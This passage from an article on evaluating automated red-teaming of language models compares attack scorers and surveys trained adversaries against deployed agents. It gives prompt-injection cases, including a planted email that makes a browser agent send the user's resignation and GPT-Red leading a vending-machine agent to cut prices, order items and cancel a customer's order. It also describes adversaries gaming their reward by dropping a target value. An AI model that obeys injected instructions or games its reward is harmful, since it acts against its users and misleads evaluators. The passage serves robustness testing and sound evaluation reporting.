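where *c* is that rating, and a rating below 0.25 counted as a break. The researchers removed attempts with a technical failure from training, so that an outage couldn't pass for a successful attack.

In one task, the adversary had to write a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, in a form that a detector would miss. It could cheat by leaving the number out or changing a digit, because the detector would then have nothing to find. The bank's training reward already gave credit only if a direct match found the required value. But direct matching can also reject a genuine attack that disguises the value in a recoverable form.

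Liu and colleagues therefore tested more flexible checkers on 800 texts written by adversaries and 1,200 adapted from a public collection. One checker turned each text into an image, transcribed the image and looked for a match. The others were Claude Opus 4.8 and Jev, a commercial model that returns decisions instead of text. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Checker | Adversary's texts: value wrongly called absent | Adversary's texts: value wrongly called present | Public texts: value wrongly called absent | Public texts: value wrongly called present |
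|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription and matching | 19.0 | 5.0 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Jev | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Opus and Jev were much better than transcription at recognising disguised values. On the adversaries' texts, they differed by only about four out of 800.

The other error was crediting the adversary when the victim broke a different policy from the one targeted. In the paper's invented example, the adversary's goal is to get a cake recipe, but the victim reveals someone's email address instead. Revealing the address is a real failure, but recording it under the recipe goal would make a count of failures by type wrong.

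Opus scored the attacks on policies, and the researchers searched those it counted as successes for written explanations that suggested this mistake. One author reviewed 274 attacks with such explanations and confirmed that none had achieved its goal. Jev rejected 223 of the 274, or 81.4%. In a wider comparison, it also rejected about a third of the breaks Opus had credited, so general strictness may explain part of this result. The 274 cases were chosen because they looked wrong, so they don't show how common the mistake is.

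In the wider comparison, Jev agreed with Opus 80.3% of the time. Laya, a small open model, agreed 52.7% of the time before training on Opus's labels and 92.3% afterwards. These figures don't show that Laya is the better scorer. The published precision and recall imply that Opus credited a break in about 57% of Jev's cases but only 21% of Laya's, so a scorer that never credited a break would have agreed with Opus on 79% of Laya's cases. Laya may also have learned Opus's mistakes, and the researchers didn't test it on the 274 false successes.

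All these comparisons used recorded or prepared texts. Liu and colleagues did not test replacing the scorer during training, so nobody knows whether a better scorer would have led their adversary to different attacks. To find out, they would need to train adversaries with each scorer and have people label the resulting attacks.

### Adversaries aimed at deployed products

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an adversary trained to attack the company's own browser agent, which reads web pages and emails and acts for the user. Before settling on an attack, the adversary can try it in a simulator and see the browser agent's reasoning and actions. The post describes the success signal as sparse and delayed, because some attacks unfold over tens or hundreds of steps.

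In one example, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI says the adversary found a new class of attacks, including strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or outside reports. The company then trained a new version of the agent against such attacks.

The post gives no reward formula, success rate, budget, number of training runs or number of attack families. It is good evidence that the agent had weaknesses, but it doesn't show how many remain.

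According to OpenAI's later account of GPT-Red, the reward for prompt injection depends on whether the attack kept to the test's restrictions and achieved its goal. For requests that the victim should refuse, a rubric measures how close the victim's answer comes to the most harmful one possible, so the adversary also gets some reward for partial progress.

GPT-Red's clearest success was against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The agent's actions show that the attacks worked, so confirming this doesn't require an automated scorer.

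OpenAI's July 2026 post on GPT-Red reports that it found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of test scenarios, while human testers had succeeded in 13%. Access to the victim model probably explains part of this gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human testers when it couldn't query the victim, and much better when it could. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red missed.

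GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from GPT-Red. Its failure rate varies widely with the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from a 2025 competition | 0%, after correcting one scoring error |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red with repeated access to the victim, in the competition's scenarios | under 4% |
| Strong attacks and types of task held out of training | from 11% to just under 50% |

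Wallace and colleagues warn that scoring errors can make a perfect result impossible, so the true rates in the last row may be lower. GPT-Red trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so an adversary trained against GPT-5.6 might do better, as the retrained adversary did in the three-family example.

Anthropic reports allowing 100 attempts per environment in its attacks on Claude Opus 4.5's browser use, and says that a 1% success rate is still a meaningful risk. That rate is the share of individual attacks that succeed, so the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds could be much higher.

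The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if future attacks came from the same source as those scenarios, this result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. The article also reports a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a different test.

### What an evaluation should report

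An evaluation should give the full reward formula, including its weights and limits, because the reward affects which weaknesses the adversary misses. If the adversary earned nothing for variety, for example, a success rate of zero after a repair is weaker evidence of robustness.

Testers should report the scorer's error rates along with the success rate. They should measure those error rates on the adversary's own attacks, counting false successes and missed successes separately. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting error rates for each victim and each attack method, because a single average can hide the differences that make a comparison misleading.

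The adversary's budget should include its training, the number of attempts per request and its access to the victim. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%, but the first had 392 attempts per request and the second had one. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. In their own test on an older model, Llama 2 7B, repeating each plain request 50 times gave a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 attack methods in another study had reached 88%, though with a different scorer.

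VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only one had published attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, from 1 to 200. It also cites an outside test of GPT-5.2 in which the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when attacks could continue over several turns.

The number of training runs matters because an adversary may find a weakness in some runs and miss it in others. If each run has a one in five chance of finding a family of attacks, a single run misses it 80% of the time, and five runs all miss it 33% of the time. Bringing that below 5% would take 14 runs. Reporting only the strongest run would hide how much luck was involved.

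To show coverage, the tester should list attempts and confirmed successes for each attack family. In the three-family example, 1,000 attempts by the collapsed adversary after the repair would give 0 successes out of 1,000 for the first family and 0 out of 0 for each of the other two. A single overall success rate of zero would hide that the adversary never tried those two families. The tester should also say who defined the families.

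Finally, the results should cover adversaries trained on more than one reward, such as one for success alone and one that also penalizes crowding. The humanoid robot that seemed almost immune to an adversary trained with one exploration bonus often failed against an adversary trained with another. If adversaries trained on several quite different rewards all fail, the choice of reward is less likely to have hidden a weakness.

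### Whether this costs too much

A developer could object that this would take too much computing. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, so repeating it five times under each of three rewards would mean fifteen runs of that size.

Much of the list takes very little work, though. The developer already knows the reward formula, the budget and the number of runs. Checking a random sample of 200 claimed successes by hand would estimate the scorer's precision to within about 7 percentage points. Sorting stored attacks into families requires no further training.

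Repeated runs and extra rewards take the most compute. A tester could train several small adversaries instead of one large one, but this might miss attacks that take longer to learn. Wallace and colleagues found that some of their adversary's stronger and more complex attacks appeared only late in training. A developer with enough compute for only one large run can still publish the result, as long as the claim is limited to what that adversary found with that reward and that amount of compute.
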